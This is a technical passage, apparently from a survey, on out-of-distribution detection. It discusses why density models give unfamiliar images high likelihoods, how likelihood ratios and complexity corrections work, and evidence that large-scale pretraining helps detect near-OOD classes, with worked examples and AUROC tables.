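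Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain this with a standard identity. If inputs come from an unfamiliar distribution Q, then

average of log p(x) = −KL(Q ‖ p) − H(Q).

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the model p fits Q. The second is the entropy of Q, which is low for simple pictures. The model can fit an unfamiliar distribution badly and still assign it a high average likelihood because the distribution's entropy is low.

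For example, suppose the familiar data follow a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions and the model matches it exactly. The unfamiliar data follow another Gaussian with the same centre and half the standard deviation. Compared with familiar data, the divergence lowers their average log-likelihood by 0.318 nats per dimension, but their lower entropy raises it by 0.693, for a net gain of 0.375 nats per dimension, or 1,152 in total. The model therefore assigns unfamiliar inputs much higher likelihoods. Yet they lie about 28 from the origin and familiar inputs about 55, so distance alone would separate the two almost perfectly.

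This example needs no neural network, and Wang and colleagues found the same failure on real pictures with a Gaussian model, which had an AUROC of 2% for house numbers against CIFAR-10. But *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (Just and Ghosal, 2019) reports an AUROC of 100% for a Gaussian model on the same pair of datasets. The two groups prepared the pictures differently, which may explain the contradiction. Just and Ghosal also argue that comparing the variance of individual pixels is misleading, because a ball in the hole of a ring has the same centre as the ring and a smaller spread but doesn't touch it. A network with only three hidden units could tell most house numbers from CIFAR-10 pictures.

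### Errors in the model

If the CIFAR-10 source could never produce an image of a house number, a perfect model would give every such image a density of zero. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath think this assumption about the source is plausible, though it cannot be tested, and conclude that learned models are mistaken when they give house numbers high likelihoods. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that poor fit may be part of the cause, because the divergence in their identity would otherwise be infinite.

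Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath show how a model with such a large mistake can still generate good CIFAR-10 pictures and hardly ever a house number. Suppose there are a million possible familiar pictures, all equally probable, and 10,000 unfamiliar ones. A model spreads 1% of the probability evenly over the unfamiliar pictures and the other 99% evenly over the familiar ones. Each unfamiliar picture then has a probability of 1 in a million, slightly higher than the 0.99 in a million for each familiar one.

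The model ranks every unfamiliar picture above every familiar one, yet 99% of the pictures it generates are familiar. Its average log-likelihood on familiar pictures falls only from −13.8155 to −13.8255. If there were just 100 unfamiliar pictures, moving 0.01% of the probability to them would be enough to produce the same ranking, and the average would fall by only 0.0001. Training to maximise likelihood therefore does very little to correct such an error. The argument works only if unfamiliar pictures are much less varied than familiar ones, which is plausible for smooth digits compared with textured photographs.

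The design of the network also affects detection. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath cite earlier work that replaced Glow's convolutional layers, which process small patches of a picture, with fully connected ones. Detection improved on the difficult pairs even though the likelihoods got worse. Zhang and colleagues also trained an improved PixelCNN to lower the density of particular unfamiliar pictures, and it kept high likelihoods for familiar ones. The same family of models therefore includes some that can tell these pictures apart, but ordinary training doesn't find them. Training a model this way, like outlier exposure, requires unfamiliar examples.

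### A change of coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh argue that better models would not settle the matter, because a density depends on the units and coordinates in which a developer writes down the data. Let z = f(x) be an invertible relabelling of the inputs, so that z and x contain exactly the same information. The probability in a small interval must stay the same, but the interval's width changes by a factor of |f′(x)|. The density in the new coordinate is therefore

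p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|.

Suppose familiar inputs are numbers x between 0 and 1 with density 2x. The density is 0.2 at x = 0.1 and 1.8 at x = 0.9, so 0.1 looks less familiar. If we record z = x³ instead, the density becomes 2x/(3x²) = 2/(3x), because the slope of x³ is 3x². The density is now 6.67 at the first point and 0.74 at the second, so the second looks less familiar. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, a detector that uses the density of x flags inputs with x below about 0.22, while one that uses the density of z flags inputs with x above about 0.97, even though both model the same data perfectly.

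The same kind of relabelling can produce almost any ranking. If the new coordinate is a function of x with slope p(x)/s(x), where s(x) is any chosen positive score, the new density at each point is p(x) / [p(x)/s(x)] = s(x). In several dimensions, stretching one coordinate is enough. In the example, z = x² makes the density 1 everywhere, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can distinguish any inputs. Le Lan and Dinh also prove that, in two or more dimensions, a relabelling can swap the densities of two chosen points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Requiring the relabelled data to follow a standard Gaussian, as Glow does, therefore doesn't determine which inputs look familiar.

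Camera settings and file formats are also choices of coordinates, though nobody makes them to fool a detector. Le Lan and Dinh construct a picture in which most pixels are near-black, about one in 1,000 is white, and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. A viewer would see the white pixels as unusual. The near-black pixels are about 1,000 times as common as the white ones, but they are spread over 1,000 times as many shades, so both have the same density. A perfect density model would therefore flag only the dark grey pixels.

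Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath reply that inputs outside the support of the familiar data have zero density in every coordinate system, so no change of coordinates can give them a higher density than familiar inputs. This is correct, but it helps only if the familiar and unfamiliar data have disjoint supports and the model learns where the familiar support ends. Le Lan and Dinh point out that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the data gives every possible image a positive density, and that deep density models spread some probability everywhere anyway.

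### Comparing the density with a background

A ratio of two densities avoids the coordinate problem, because a relabelling divides both by the same |f′(x)|. The score is

log p(x) − log p_0(x),

where p_0 is a background model. This is the optimal score if p_0 is the distribution of unfamiliar inputs, so choosing a background amounts to guessing what they look like. On average, the ratio also cancels the entropy term that favours simple pictures.

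Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, developed a version for identifying bacteria from their DNA. The likelihood of a sequence depended heavily on how many of its letters were G or C, which is a poor indicator of whether the species is new. They trained the background model on the same sequences after changing letters at random, usually at 10% to 20% of positions. This destroyed the patterns specific to a species but kept much of the overall composition. The ratio raised the AUROC for newly discovered bacteria from 62.6% to 75.5%. The method relies on both models capturing the background equally well and on unfamiliar inputs differing in the specific patterns.

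Serrà and colleagues use an image compressor as the background. If the compressor needs L(x) bits, they set p_0(x) = 2^(−L(x)), which subtracts the picture's complexity from its score. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC for house numbers from 8.3% to 95.0%. For CIFAR-100, the AUROC was only 73.6% with Glow and 53.5% with the improved PixelCNN. Even the 73.6% overstates the method's performance, because Serrà and colleagues compared unfamiliar pictures with the training pictures. Held-out CIFAR-10 pictures, which are familiar, had an AUROC of 61.8% in the same comparison.

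A correction for simple pictures can also spoil detection of complex ones. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) compared scores for a VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST. The table gives AUROC for four of its eight unfamiliar test sets:

| Unfamiliar pictures | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Complexity correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 16.5% | 86.4% | 93.2% |
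| House numbers | 99.8% | 54.6% | 99.9% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 100.0% | 99.1% | 50.8% |
| Random noise | 100.0% | 100.0% | 49.0% |

Both corrections repair the failure on digits, and each reduces an almost perfect result elsewhere to little better than guessing.

Choi and colleagues instead used an ensemble of five Glow models. They scored each input by its average log-likelihood across the models minus the variance, which penalises disagreement between them. The score had an AUROC of 100% for house numbers and 99.7% for faces. Nalisnick and colleagues had found that merely averaging the likelihoods of five models made almost no difference, so the gain must come from the variance term. Choi and colleagues could not fully explain why the score worked, since their analysis of a Gaussian suggested that it shouldn't detect points outside the typical set.

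### Looking for patterns in the noise

A likelihood reduces a picture to one number, and very different pictures can share it. For example, if a flow turns a picture into a list that repeats the same two numbers, the list plainly isn't random noise, but it can lie at exactly the expected distance from the origin and pass a typicality test. Wang and colleagues therefore predict each pixel value from the earlier ones and check whether the prediction errors are correlated. For familiar pictures, they should not be.

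With the improved PixelCNN trained on CIFAR-10, this test had an AUROC of 83% for house numbers and 97% for faces. The AUROC fell to 58% when the unfamiliar pictures were CIFAR-100 classes with quite different subjects, although a version based on a VAE reached 84%. A version using only a linear model scored 95% on house numbers. Wang and colleagues infer that a detector can solve the usual benchmarks by using differences in texture, without identifying what the pictures show.

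In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) apply a related idea to continuous flows, which gradually transform a picture into noise. They find that unfamiliar pictures become highly atypical noise, with irregularities that the likelihood does not capture, and they test for those irregularities. They report that the test strictly controls false alarms and is not biased towards simple pictures. It can still miss unfamiliar pictures that do not produce the irregularities it measures. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath proved that for essentially any score computed from one input, there is an unfamiliar distribution on which a detector using that score does no better than guessing.

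Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, distorts each picture before giving it to the flow model, with stronger distortion the less the picture resembles a stored bank of familiar ones. Distortion makes pictures more complex and so lowers their likelihood. As a result, familiar pictures score higher than unfamiliar ones on standard benchmarks, as they should. The same happened when the flow model received meaningless noise in place of the picture, which suggests that the detection comes mostly from the comparison with the stored pictures and that the density model adds little. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still describes the tendency to assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar data as a limit on likelihood scores. Its alternative tests whole batches and compares responses from many parts of a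 density model, so it doesn't address the case of a single input.

### Diffusion models and densities of features

Diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step, have the same weakness. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that a picture's complexity strongly affects the likelihood these models assign to it. It proposed a ratio that corrects for complexity and performs about as well as other generative methods. Better generation has not solved the problem. Li and colleagues report that a Diffusion Transformer, a more recent design, can fail catastrophically as a detector.

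Density models may fail because they model pixels, where texture dominates the likelihood. To test this, Järve and colleagues trained a diffusion model on the internal features of a pretrained image classifier and compared its likelihoods with the detectors in the OpenOOD benchmark. The Mahalanobis score, a simpler density model of features, performs very differently on house numbers and scenery, so using features is not enough by itself. Moving from pixels to features is also a change of coordinates, and Le Lan and Dinh's argument applies even to features that describe only the meaning of a picture. A developer therefore needs a reason to expect unfamiliar inputs to have low density in the chosen features.

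## The case that large-scale pretraining makes close unfamiliar classes detectable

Large-scale pretraining may supply features that separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Developers first train a network on a large, varied collection of data and then use it as a backbone, a source of features for a narrower task. The main hope is to improve detection of near-OOD inputs, where earlier detectors did worst. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) reports that, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the best earlier AUROC was about 99% for house numbers but only about 85% for CIFAR-10, whose ten animal and vehicle classes resemble many of the familiar ones.

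A narrow classifier has little need for the features that would separate close classes. If its only classes are "dog" and "truck", it can recognise a dog by its fur and legs, but a wolf has both. A network that has learned to distinguish thousands of classes, including many breeds of dog, needs finer features, such as the shape of the muzzle. If those features survive when developers adapt the network to dogs and trucks, its representation of a wolf can be at a distance from its representations of dogs. Fort and colleagues expect pretraining to reduce shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a simple cue that works on the training data. Detection still isn't guaranteed, because pretraining may not have taught the network the distinction that a particular unfamiliar class requires.

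### Fine-tuned transformers

Fort and colleagues used the Vision Transformer (ViT), a network that divides a picture into patches and repeatedly combines information across them. Its developers had pretrained it on ImageNet-21k, a version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. Fort and colleagues fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100, continuing to train all its weights on that narrower task, and scored inputs by the Mahalanobis distance between features. The best version reached an AUROC of 96.23% at distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images, and 98.52% when the two datasets swapped roles.

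They repeated the test with other networks, all pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100:

| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, smaller (convolutional) | 87.01% | 81.71% | 81.15% |
| BiT, larger (convolutional) | 91.55% | 90.10% | 83.69% |
| MLP-Mixer (fully connected layers) | 90.40% | 95.31% | 90.22% |
| ViT | 90.95% | 95.53% | 91.89% |
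| ViT on top of a convolutional network | 91.71% | 96.23% | 92.08% |

The smaller BiT network did worse than the best earlier method, so pretraining on many classes is not enough by itself. The larger BiT classified familiar pictures slightly better than the plain ViT but was five points worse at detection. The transformer's attention doesn't seem essential, since MLP-Mixer has none and came close to ViT.

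Labels in the pretraining data also helped. A ViT pretrained without labels reached 88.78%, but it was also less accurate on CIFAR-100 than the ordinary ViT. To compare the two at about equal accuracy, Fort and colleagues stopped fine-tuning another copy of the ordinary ViT early. That copy reached 93.05%, so labels account for roughly four points. The ViT pretrained without labels still beat the earlier 85%.

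The second main result is on the bacteria benchmark of Ren and colleagues, where the familiar DNA sequences come from ten classes known before 2011 and the unfamiliar test sequences come from 60 classes discovered after 2016. Fort and colleagues hid 15% of the letters in each sequence, trained a transformer to fill them in, and then fine-tuned it to recognise the ten familiar classes. The AUROC was 77.49%, which they compare with 66% for the best earlier method based on a classifier. But the likelihood ratio of Ren and colleagues had reached 75.5%, so the gain over the best earlier method of any kind was only about two points. At a threshold that catches 95% of the unfamiliar sequences, the new detector also flags 68% of the familiar ones.

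### How people do on the same pictures

Fort and colleagues also roughly estimated human performance by doing the task themselves. Over three sessions, they looked at 3,780 pictures from the two CIFAR collections and clicked on every one that seemed to belong to one of CIFAR-10's ten classes. Their average AUROC was 95.90%, almost the same as the network's.

The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the people gave yes-or-no answers and the network produces a graded score. For yes-or-no answers, AUROC is the average of the share of CIFAR-10 pictures accepted and the share of CIFAR-100 pictures rejected, so the people's 95.90% means an average error of about 4%. When the network's threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar pictures, it also flags 18.7% of the familiar ones, an average error of about 12%. The people probably made fewer mistakes, although Fort and colleagues don't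 present their own result as the best that people can do.

Some of the network's errors came from errors in the data, which no detector could get right except by luck. The "unfamiliar" pictures that the network scored as most familiar included a fox that CIFAR-10 labels as a cat and a kangaroo that CIFAR-10 labels as a deer. Vans appear among both CIFAR-10's automobiles and CIFAR-100's buses.

### A few examples, or only names

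Detection improved further when the developer had a few examples of the unfamiliar classes. Fort and colleagues trained a small classifier on the fine-tuned network's features, with 100 outputs for the familiar classes and ten for the unfamiliar ones. They scored each input by the total probability the classifier gave the 100 familiar classes. One picture of each unfamiliar class raised the AUROC to 98.70%, and ten of each raised it to 99.46%. On the bacteria benchmark, 100 sequences from each unfamiliar class raised it to 88.49%. The test inputs came from the same classes as the examples, so the method suits a developer who has already found some outliers and wants to detect similar ones.

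A network that connects pictures with text can detect unfamiliar classes using only class names. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pictures and their captions, so that a picture and a matching description get similar features. To classify a picture, CLIP computes its similarity to each candidate label and converts these similarities into probabilities with a softmax. Fort and colleagues added the names of unfamiliar classes to the candidate labels and summed the probabilities of the familiar ones.

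Suppose the familiar names are "bus" and "pickup truck", and a picture of an automobile has a scaled similarity of 4 to "bus" and 5 to "pickup truck". With only these two names, CLIP assigns "pickup truck" a probability of 73%, which looks fairly confident. If the developer adds "automobile", with a similarity of 7, the two familiar names together get only 16%, and a detector can flag the picture.

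| Familiar pictures | Unfamiliar pictures | AUROC, familiar names only | AUROC, with unfamiliar names |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 69.49% | 94.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.17% | 94.68% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 93.05% | 99.67% |

For the house numbers, the only added name was "number". The first two rows end at the same figure because the method sorts pictures between two lists of names, and swapping which list counts as familiar changes nothing. The method needs no unfamiliar pictures, but the developer has to know which names to add. When Fort and colleagues used "the opposite of" each familiar name instead, the AUROC for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 was 61.37%, below the result without added names.

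### Frozen features without labels

Fort and colleagues found that a pretrained ViT could tell CIFAR-100 classes apart before fine-tuning, but that its outlier scores did not separate well until afterwards. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) tested whether newer networks still need fine-tuning. They kept every backbone's weights frozen and gave their detectors familiar examples without class labels. The study covers 59 backbone-task pairings, 51 in vision and eight in language.

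They compared two detectors. The simpler one uses the Mahalanobis distance. Because it has no class labels, it fits a single Gaussian to the features of all familiar examples instead of one per class.

The other, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the features to estimate how their log-density changes from place to place. If s(z) is the gradient of the log-density at the feature vector z and κ(z) is minus the sum of its second derivatives, one for each dimension, the statistic is

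T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / κ(z).

For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, s(z) is −z and κ(z) is d, so T(z) is ‖z‖²/d. T(z) is close to 1 for nearly all samples and 0 at the centre. ReSCOPED flags values of T that are rare among familiar inputs, so it can catch an input whose density is unusually high, as a typicality test can.

ReSCOPED reached 94.3% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 using features from the largest tested version of DINOv3, a vision network that Meta pretrained without labels. This is within two points of Fort and colleagues' result, which required labels and fine-tuning.

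Barkley and colleagues also ran harder tests, with 200 ImageNet classes as the familiar data and two collections of similar-looking unfamiliar pictures, SSB-hard and NINCO. The table gives AUROC:

| DINOv3 size | SSB-hard, Mahalanobis | SSB-hard, ReSCOPED | NINCO, Mahalanobis | NINCO, ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 71.4% | 61.7% | 70.0% | 61.2% |
| Base | 79.5% | 82.9% | 80.0% | 83.8% |
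| Large | 86.5% | 85.5% | 90.8% | 91.0% |

Both detectors improve as the network gets larger, and the average gap between them shrinks from 9.3 points to 3.7 and then 0.5. Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as the features get better. Their evidence covers three network sizes and two detectors, and the better detector is not the same at every size. Even the large network is well short of perfect on SSB-hard, and *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) reports that another strong pretrained network still misses 12% to 19% of unfamiliar pictures on three carefully cleaned tests.

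Larger networks did not always do better. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector fell slightly, from 99.7% with the small network to 98.3% with the large one. The newest network was not always the best either. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the same detector reached 92.3% with the base-sized DINOv3 and 95.2% with a DINOv2 network of the same size.

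The language results are also mixed. Barkley and colleagues averaged the internal features of Qwen3, a family of language models from Alibaba, over all the words in a text. On CLINC150, where the task is to spot requests that a virtual assistant was not built to handle, the Mahalanobis AUROC rose from 85.6% with the smallest model to 90.3% with the largest. Fine-tuned versions of BERT, an older and much smaller model, reached at most 82.1%. On a test that mixes film reviews with other kinds of text, the largest Qwen3 model reached 95.1%, below both frozen BERT (96.5%) and a fine-tuned version (98.1%).

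Whether to fine-tune may depend on the familiar data. In *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used all 1,000 classes of the standard ImageNet dataset as the familiar data. Frozen DINOv2 features with a nearest-neighbour score gave an average FPR@95 of 29.27% over four unfamiliar test sets, and ordinary fine-tuning made the result worse on three of them. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of fitting boundaries around so many classes with limited data.

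### Classes that the backbone has already seen

CIFAR-10's classes are everyday things such as cats, ships and airplanes, and ImageNet contains many labelled pictures of them. When Fort and colleagues tested their network on these "unfamiliar" classes, its backbone had already learned to recognise such things in pretraining, and only the fine-tuning data had left them out. A high AUROC may therefore measure how well the system recognises a known object that isn't among its fine-tuning classes, and be weak evidence of how it would respond to an object absent from all its training.

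Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, studied this overlap directly. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet, froze them, and trained only a final layer to classify CIFAR-10. One set of unfamiliar pictures came from ImageNet classes that the backbone had learned from, although the pictures themselves were new to it. CIFAR-100 served as unfamiliar data without overlap. The table gives AUROC for three networks with the same architecture:

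| Pretraining | ImageNet classes, confidence | ImageNet classes, nearest neighbours | CIFAR-100, confidence | CIFAR-100, nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 95.77% | 99.99% | 88.31% | 81.55% |
| Without labels (SwAV) | 81.05% | 100.00% | 84.98% | 80.46% |
| Without labels (MoCo v2) | 69.39% | 100.00% | 84.84% | 76.97% |

Overlap did not always make detection by confidence easier. Miyai and colleagues explain that pretraining with labels groups the pictures of each class tightly, and these groups tend to lie outside the regions that the final layer assigns to familiar classes. Pretraining without labels leaves the pictures more scattered, so some fall inside those regions. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the MoCo v2 network's confidence separated the ImageNet classes from the familiar ones no better than chance. CLIP had a similar weakness when they trained a final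 layer on its features. Fine-tuning the whole network mostly removed the problem, raising MoCo v2 from 69.39% to 93.04% with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data.

The nearest-neighbour columns are weaker support for the objection than they look. Detection is almost perfect for classes in the pretraining data and much worse for CIFAR-100, but a detector could separate ImageNet pictures from CIFAR pictures by sharpness alone. CIFAR pictures are only 32 pixels wide and become blurry when enlarged for the network, while the ImageNet pictures are sharp. CIFAR-100 is also closer in content to CIFAR-10, and its lack of overlap with the pretraining data is debatable. Miyai and colleagues count it as non-overlapping because its pictures look different from ImageNet's, although many of its classes, such as buses and pickup trucks, have counterparts there.

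Defenders of pretraining can reply that overlap between the pretraining data and the unfamiliar classes is harmless for many purposes. A company that sorts photographs of dogs and trucks needs to reject a wolf, whether or not the backbone's training data included wolves. Broad pretraining makes the detector better at this if it covers most of what users will submit. But this reply applies to detection relative to a narrow task. It doesn't address inputs that are also outside the pretraining data, which are the ones that matter when asking whether the whole system has left the conditions of its training.

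The bacteria result is more direct evidence against the objection, because Fort and colleagues did not pretrain on the 60 classes used for the test. They pretrained on the familiar sequences and on unlabelled validation data, which included bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016. Pretraining still improved on the earlier classifier scores, though the final AUROC was far below those for pictures.

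New photographs offer further evidence. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *ICONIC-444*, photographed millions of small objects as they fell through an industrial sorting machine. In one test, seven kinds of almond product were familiar and other foods were near-OOD. They trained the same small network once from scratch and once starting from ImageNet pretraining:

| Detector | AUROC, from scratch | AUROC, pretrained | FPR@95, from scratch | FPR@95, pretrained |
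|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 73.14% | 87.71% | 83.54% | 59.48% |
| Nearest neighbours | 83.77% | 90.60% | 61.83% | 47.05% |
| ViM (features and logits) | 62.21% | 93.17% | 84.09% | 30.70% |
| GRAM (activation patterns in many layers) | 91.42% | 93.57% | 34.99% | 36.73% |

No pretraining collection contained these pictures, so prior exposure to them can't explain the first three detectors' gains, though ImageNet may have included similar foods. GRAM, the best detector without pretraining, gained two points of AUROC but missed slightly more unfamiliar items at the usual threshold. Pretraining made weak detectors much better but didn't produce a reliable one, since even ViM accepted almost a third of the other foods.

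A clean test would pretrain the same network twice on equally large and varied data, once with the unfamiliar classes and once without them, and then compare detection on the same pictures. The data without those classes would also have to exclude their close relatives and, for a network like CLIP, captions that describe them. Excluding only the test pictures would not be enough, because the network could still learn the classes from other pictures. Familiar and unfamiliar pictures would need the same resolution and the same kind of camera, and researchers could not use the unfamiliar classes to tune the detector.

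*Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) listed the ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10 and excluded them from a reduced version of the pretraining data. The list contains many dog breeds and bird species, and the paper notes that other selections were possible. Making such a list is much harder for hundreds of millions of pictures from the web. Researchers could instead test on things that did not exist or that nobody had described when the pretraining data were collected, much as the bacteria benchmark divides its classes by date of discovery.

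## The case that detectors answer the wrong question

Broad pretraining can give a network features that separate a wolf from a dog, but a detector still has to infer from those features where an input came from. Li and colleagues argue that the usual detectors don't do this. Feature-based scores measure whether an input's features are unusual, and confidence-based scores measure whether the classifier is unsure which familiar label to choose. Both can miss an input from a new source if it has ordinary features and gets a confident label, and they can wrongly flag a familiar input if its features are unusual or its label is uncertain. Li and colleagues attribute these errors to the mismatch between what the scores measure and where the input came from, not to any inherent difficulty in telling a dog from a truck.

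They illustrated this by training a small convolutional network on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of familiar pictures correctly. Its features for dogs, however, overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. An even smaller network, trained on automobiles and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. Such narrow classifiers are especially likely to fail this way, so the stronger evidence comes from networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

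### Overlapping features and irrelevant ones

Li and colleagues tested four ImageNet networks on three unfamiliar collections: textures, photographs of species from iNaturalist, and ImageNet-OOD, which contains classes from the larger ImageNet-21k that don't overlap in meaning with the thousand familiar classes. For each pair of network and collection, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier on the network's features, and tested it on held-out pictures. Unlike an ordinary detector, the oracle learned from unfamiliar pictures as well as familiar ones.

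They also gave the Mahalanobis detector some of this extra information. Using familiar and unfamiliar pictures together, they found the directions in which the features vary most and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the highest AUROC. With A for AUROC, the detector's error splits into three parts:

1 − A_all = (1 − A_oracle) + (A_selected − A_all) + (A_oracle − A_selected).

Here A_all uses every feature and A_selected uses only the chosen directions. Li and colleagues attribute the first part to indistinguishable features and the second to irrelevant features, and the third part is the remainder.

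Suppose familiar inputs have 100 independent features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar inputs differ only in that one feature has mean 3. An ideal linear oracle uses only that feature and reaches an AUROC of 98.3%. The Mahalanobis distance reaches 96.7% with that feature alone but only 66.7% with all 100, because random variation in the other 99 hides the shift. Of its 33.3 points of error, 30.0 come from irrelevant features, 1.7 come from indistinguishable features, and the remaining 1.6 are the gap between the oracle and the Mahalanobis distance on the one feature that differs.

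Selecting directions raised the Mahalanobis AUROC on the ImageNet networks by more than 10 points on average, and it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle for the two Vision Transformers. But the selection didn't transfer, and the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD made the smaller transformer worse at detecting textures and iNaturalist pictures. A developer who has only familiar data therefore can't tell which directions to keep.

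Balachandran (2026) proves a simple version of this limit in *Decodable but Not Detectable*. If familiar and unfamiliar features form Gaussian clouds of the same shape, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC depends on the distance between their centres, relative to the spread, but not on the direction of the shift. An oracle can learn that direction, and Balachandran's scored between 87% and 100% across 19 settings with pictures, text and documents. Its lead over the best ordinary detector was often modest. It was 0.1 points with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, 2 to 10 points in most near-OOD settings, and 28.7 points in the hardest.

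### Unsure about familiar pictures, sure about unfamiliar ones

Many ImageNet pictures show objects from several classes, so a classifier has good reason to be unsure which label to give. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these pictures and confirmed that the networks were more uncertain about them than about other familiar pictures. Scores based on logits separated these multi-class pictures from ImageNet-OOD pictures with an AUROC of only about 60%. The opposite error occurred with pictures of striped textures. The networks were as confident about them as about familiar pictures, and detection was close to chance.

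Across 14 networks and the same three unfamiliar collections, confidence had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%. Energy and two other logit-based scores also averaged more than 60%.

Li and colleagues found similar failures in BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its accuracy on familiar data was 96.3%. On SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs based on image captions, the four scores had an FPR@95 between 95.0% and 95.7%. A random score would have an FPR@95 of 95%, so the four scores were no better than chance at detecting the change of source. On QNLI, which comes from questions about Wikipedia, FPR@95 was between 82.6% and 88.4%. The failure on SNLI is less serious because SNLI uses the same three labels, so BART can still classify its sentence pairs correctly.

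### Remedies that change the training

Combining features with logits doesn't reliably improve detection. Li and colleagues added the Mahalanobis score to the confidence score, which helped some networks detect textures but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. When familiar and unfamiliar inputs have indistinguishable features, their logits are indistinguishable too, because the network computes the logits from the features.

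Another remedy is to add an "anything else" class, which at least trains the network to make the right distinction. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the familiar classes. The extra class works when developers can collect examples that resemble the unfamiliar inputs the classifier will meet.

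Outlier exposure also depends on examples, and it can damage the classifier. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to give low-confidence predictions for pictures from other ImageNet classes. Detection improved for most collections of new classes but not for handwritten digits. Accuracy fell on familiar pictures, and it fell by more than 10 points under covariate shift, which included blur, noise, fog and pictures of the same classes from other collections. The experiment used one small network and one set of outliers, so the size of these drops in accuracy may not generalise. Developers want a classifier to give the same answer when a picture of a dog becomes blurry, and training it to have low confidence on a wide range of pictures can work against that.

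### Uncertainty that shrinks as familiar data grow

Some researchers hope to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, as when a picture shows both a dog and a cat. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is right. If Θ is the model's unknown parameters, H is entropy and I is mutual information, then for a given input x

H(average prediction) = average of H(each model's prediction) + I(label; Θ).

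The last term, the epistemic part, is large when plausible models disagree, which is why ensembles can help. But as the amount of familiar data grows, fewer models remain plausible. Li and colleagues argue that in the limit only one remains, so the epistemic part vanishes even though unfamiliar inputs still exist.

For example, suppose a classifier computes the logit for "dog" against "truck" as w times a feature x, and its estimate of w from the data is 1, with a standard deviation of 1. An unfamiliar input with x = 6 has a logit of 6, with a standard deviation of 6. Averaging over the possible weights gives a confidence of about 83%. With 100 times as much familiar data, the standard deviation of w falls to about 0.1 and the confidence rises to 99.7%, even though the input is no more familiar than before.

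Li and colleagues observed this with a Bayesian final layer trained to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, its detection performance fell towards that of a single ordinary model.

The argument doesn't hold for every model, because familiar data may leave some parameters undetermined. If another feature is always zero in training, more such data won't determine its weight, and plausible models will keep making different predictions for inputs where that feature is large. Epistemic uncertainty can therefore remain for those inputs. But this uncertainty still measures differences in the predicted label, and models can predict the same wrong label for an unfamiliar input.

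### Larger networks and density models

Scale reduces these errors slowly. Li and colleagues compared 12 networks, the largest being ViT-G/14, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on 142 million pictures. Even the oracle for ViT-G/14 had an error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD. The best of six ordinary detectors did worse than the oracle for every network, and using unfamiliar pictures to select features closed much of the gap. Depending on the score, detectors using the logits of the small ResNet-18 missed 83% to 86% of ImageNet-OOD pictures. Those using the logits of ViT-G/14 did much better but were still far from reliable, missing 45% to 56%.

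In a wider comparison of 54 networks, detection by confidence generally improved with ImageNet accuracy. Among the most accurate networks, those pretrained on ImageNet-21k did markedly better on ImageNet-OOD than the others, with almost no gain in accuracy. Their pretraining data included the supposedly unfamiliar classes, which supports the worry that pretraining helps partly because the networks have already seen those classes.

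The conference version, *Position*, concerns supervised classifiers. The extended version adds that density models estimate only the density of familiar inputs, although the best detection score also depends on the density of unfamiliar ones. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) likewise treats detection as a choice between two distributions.

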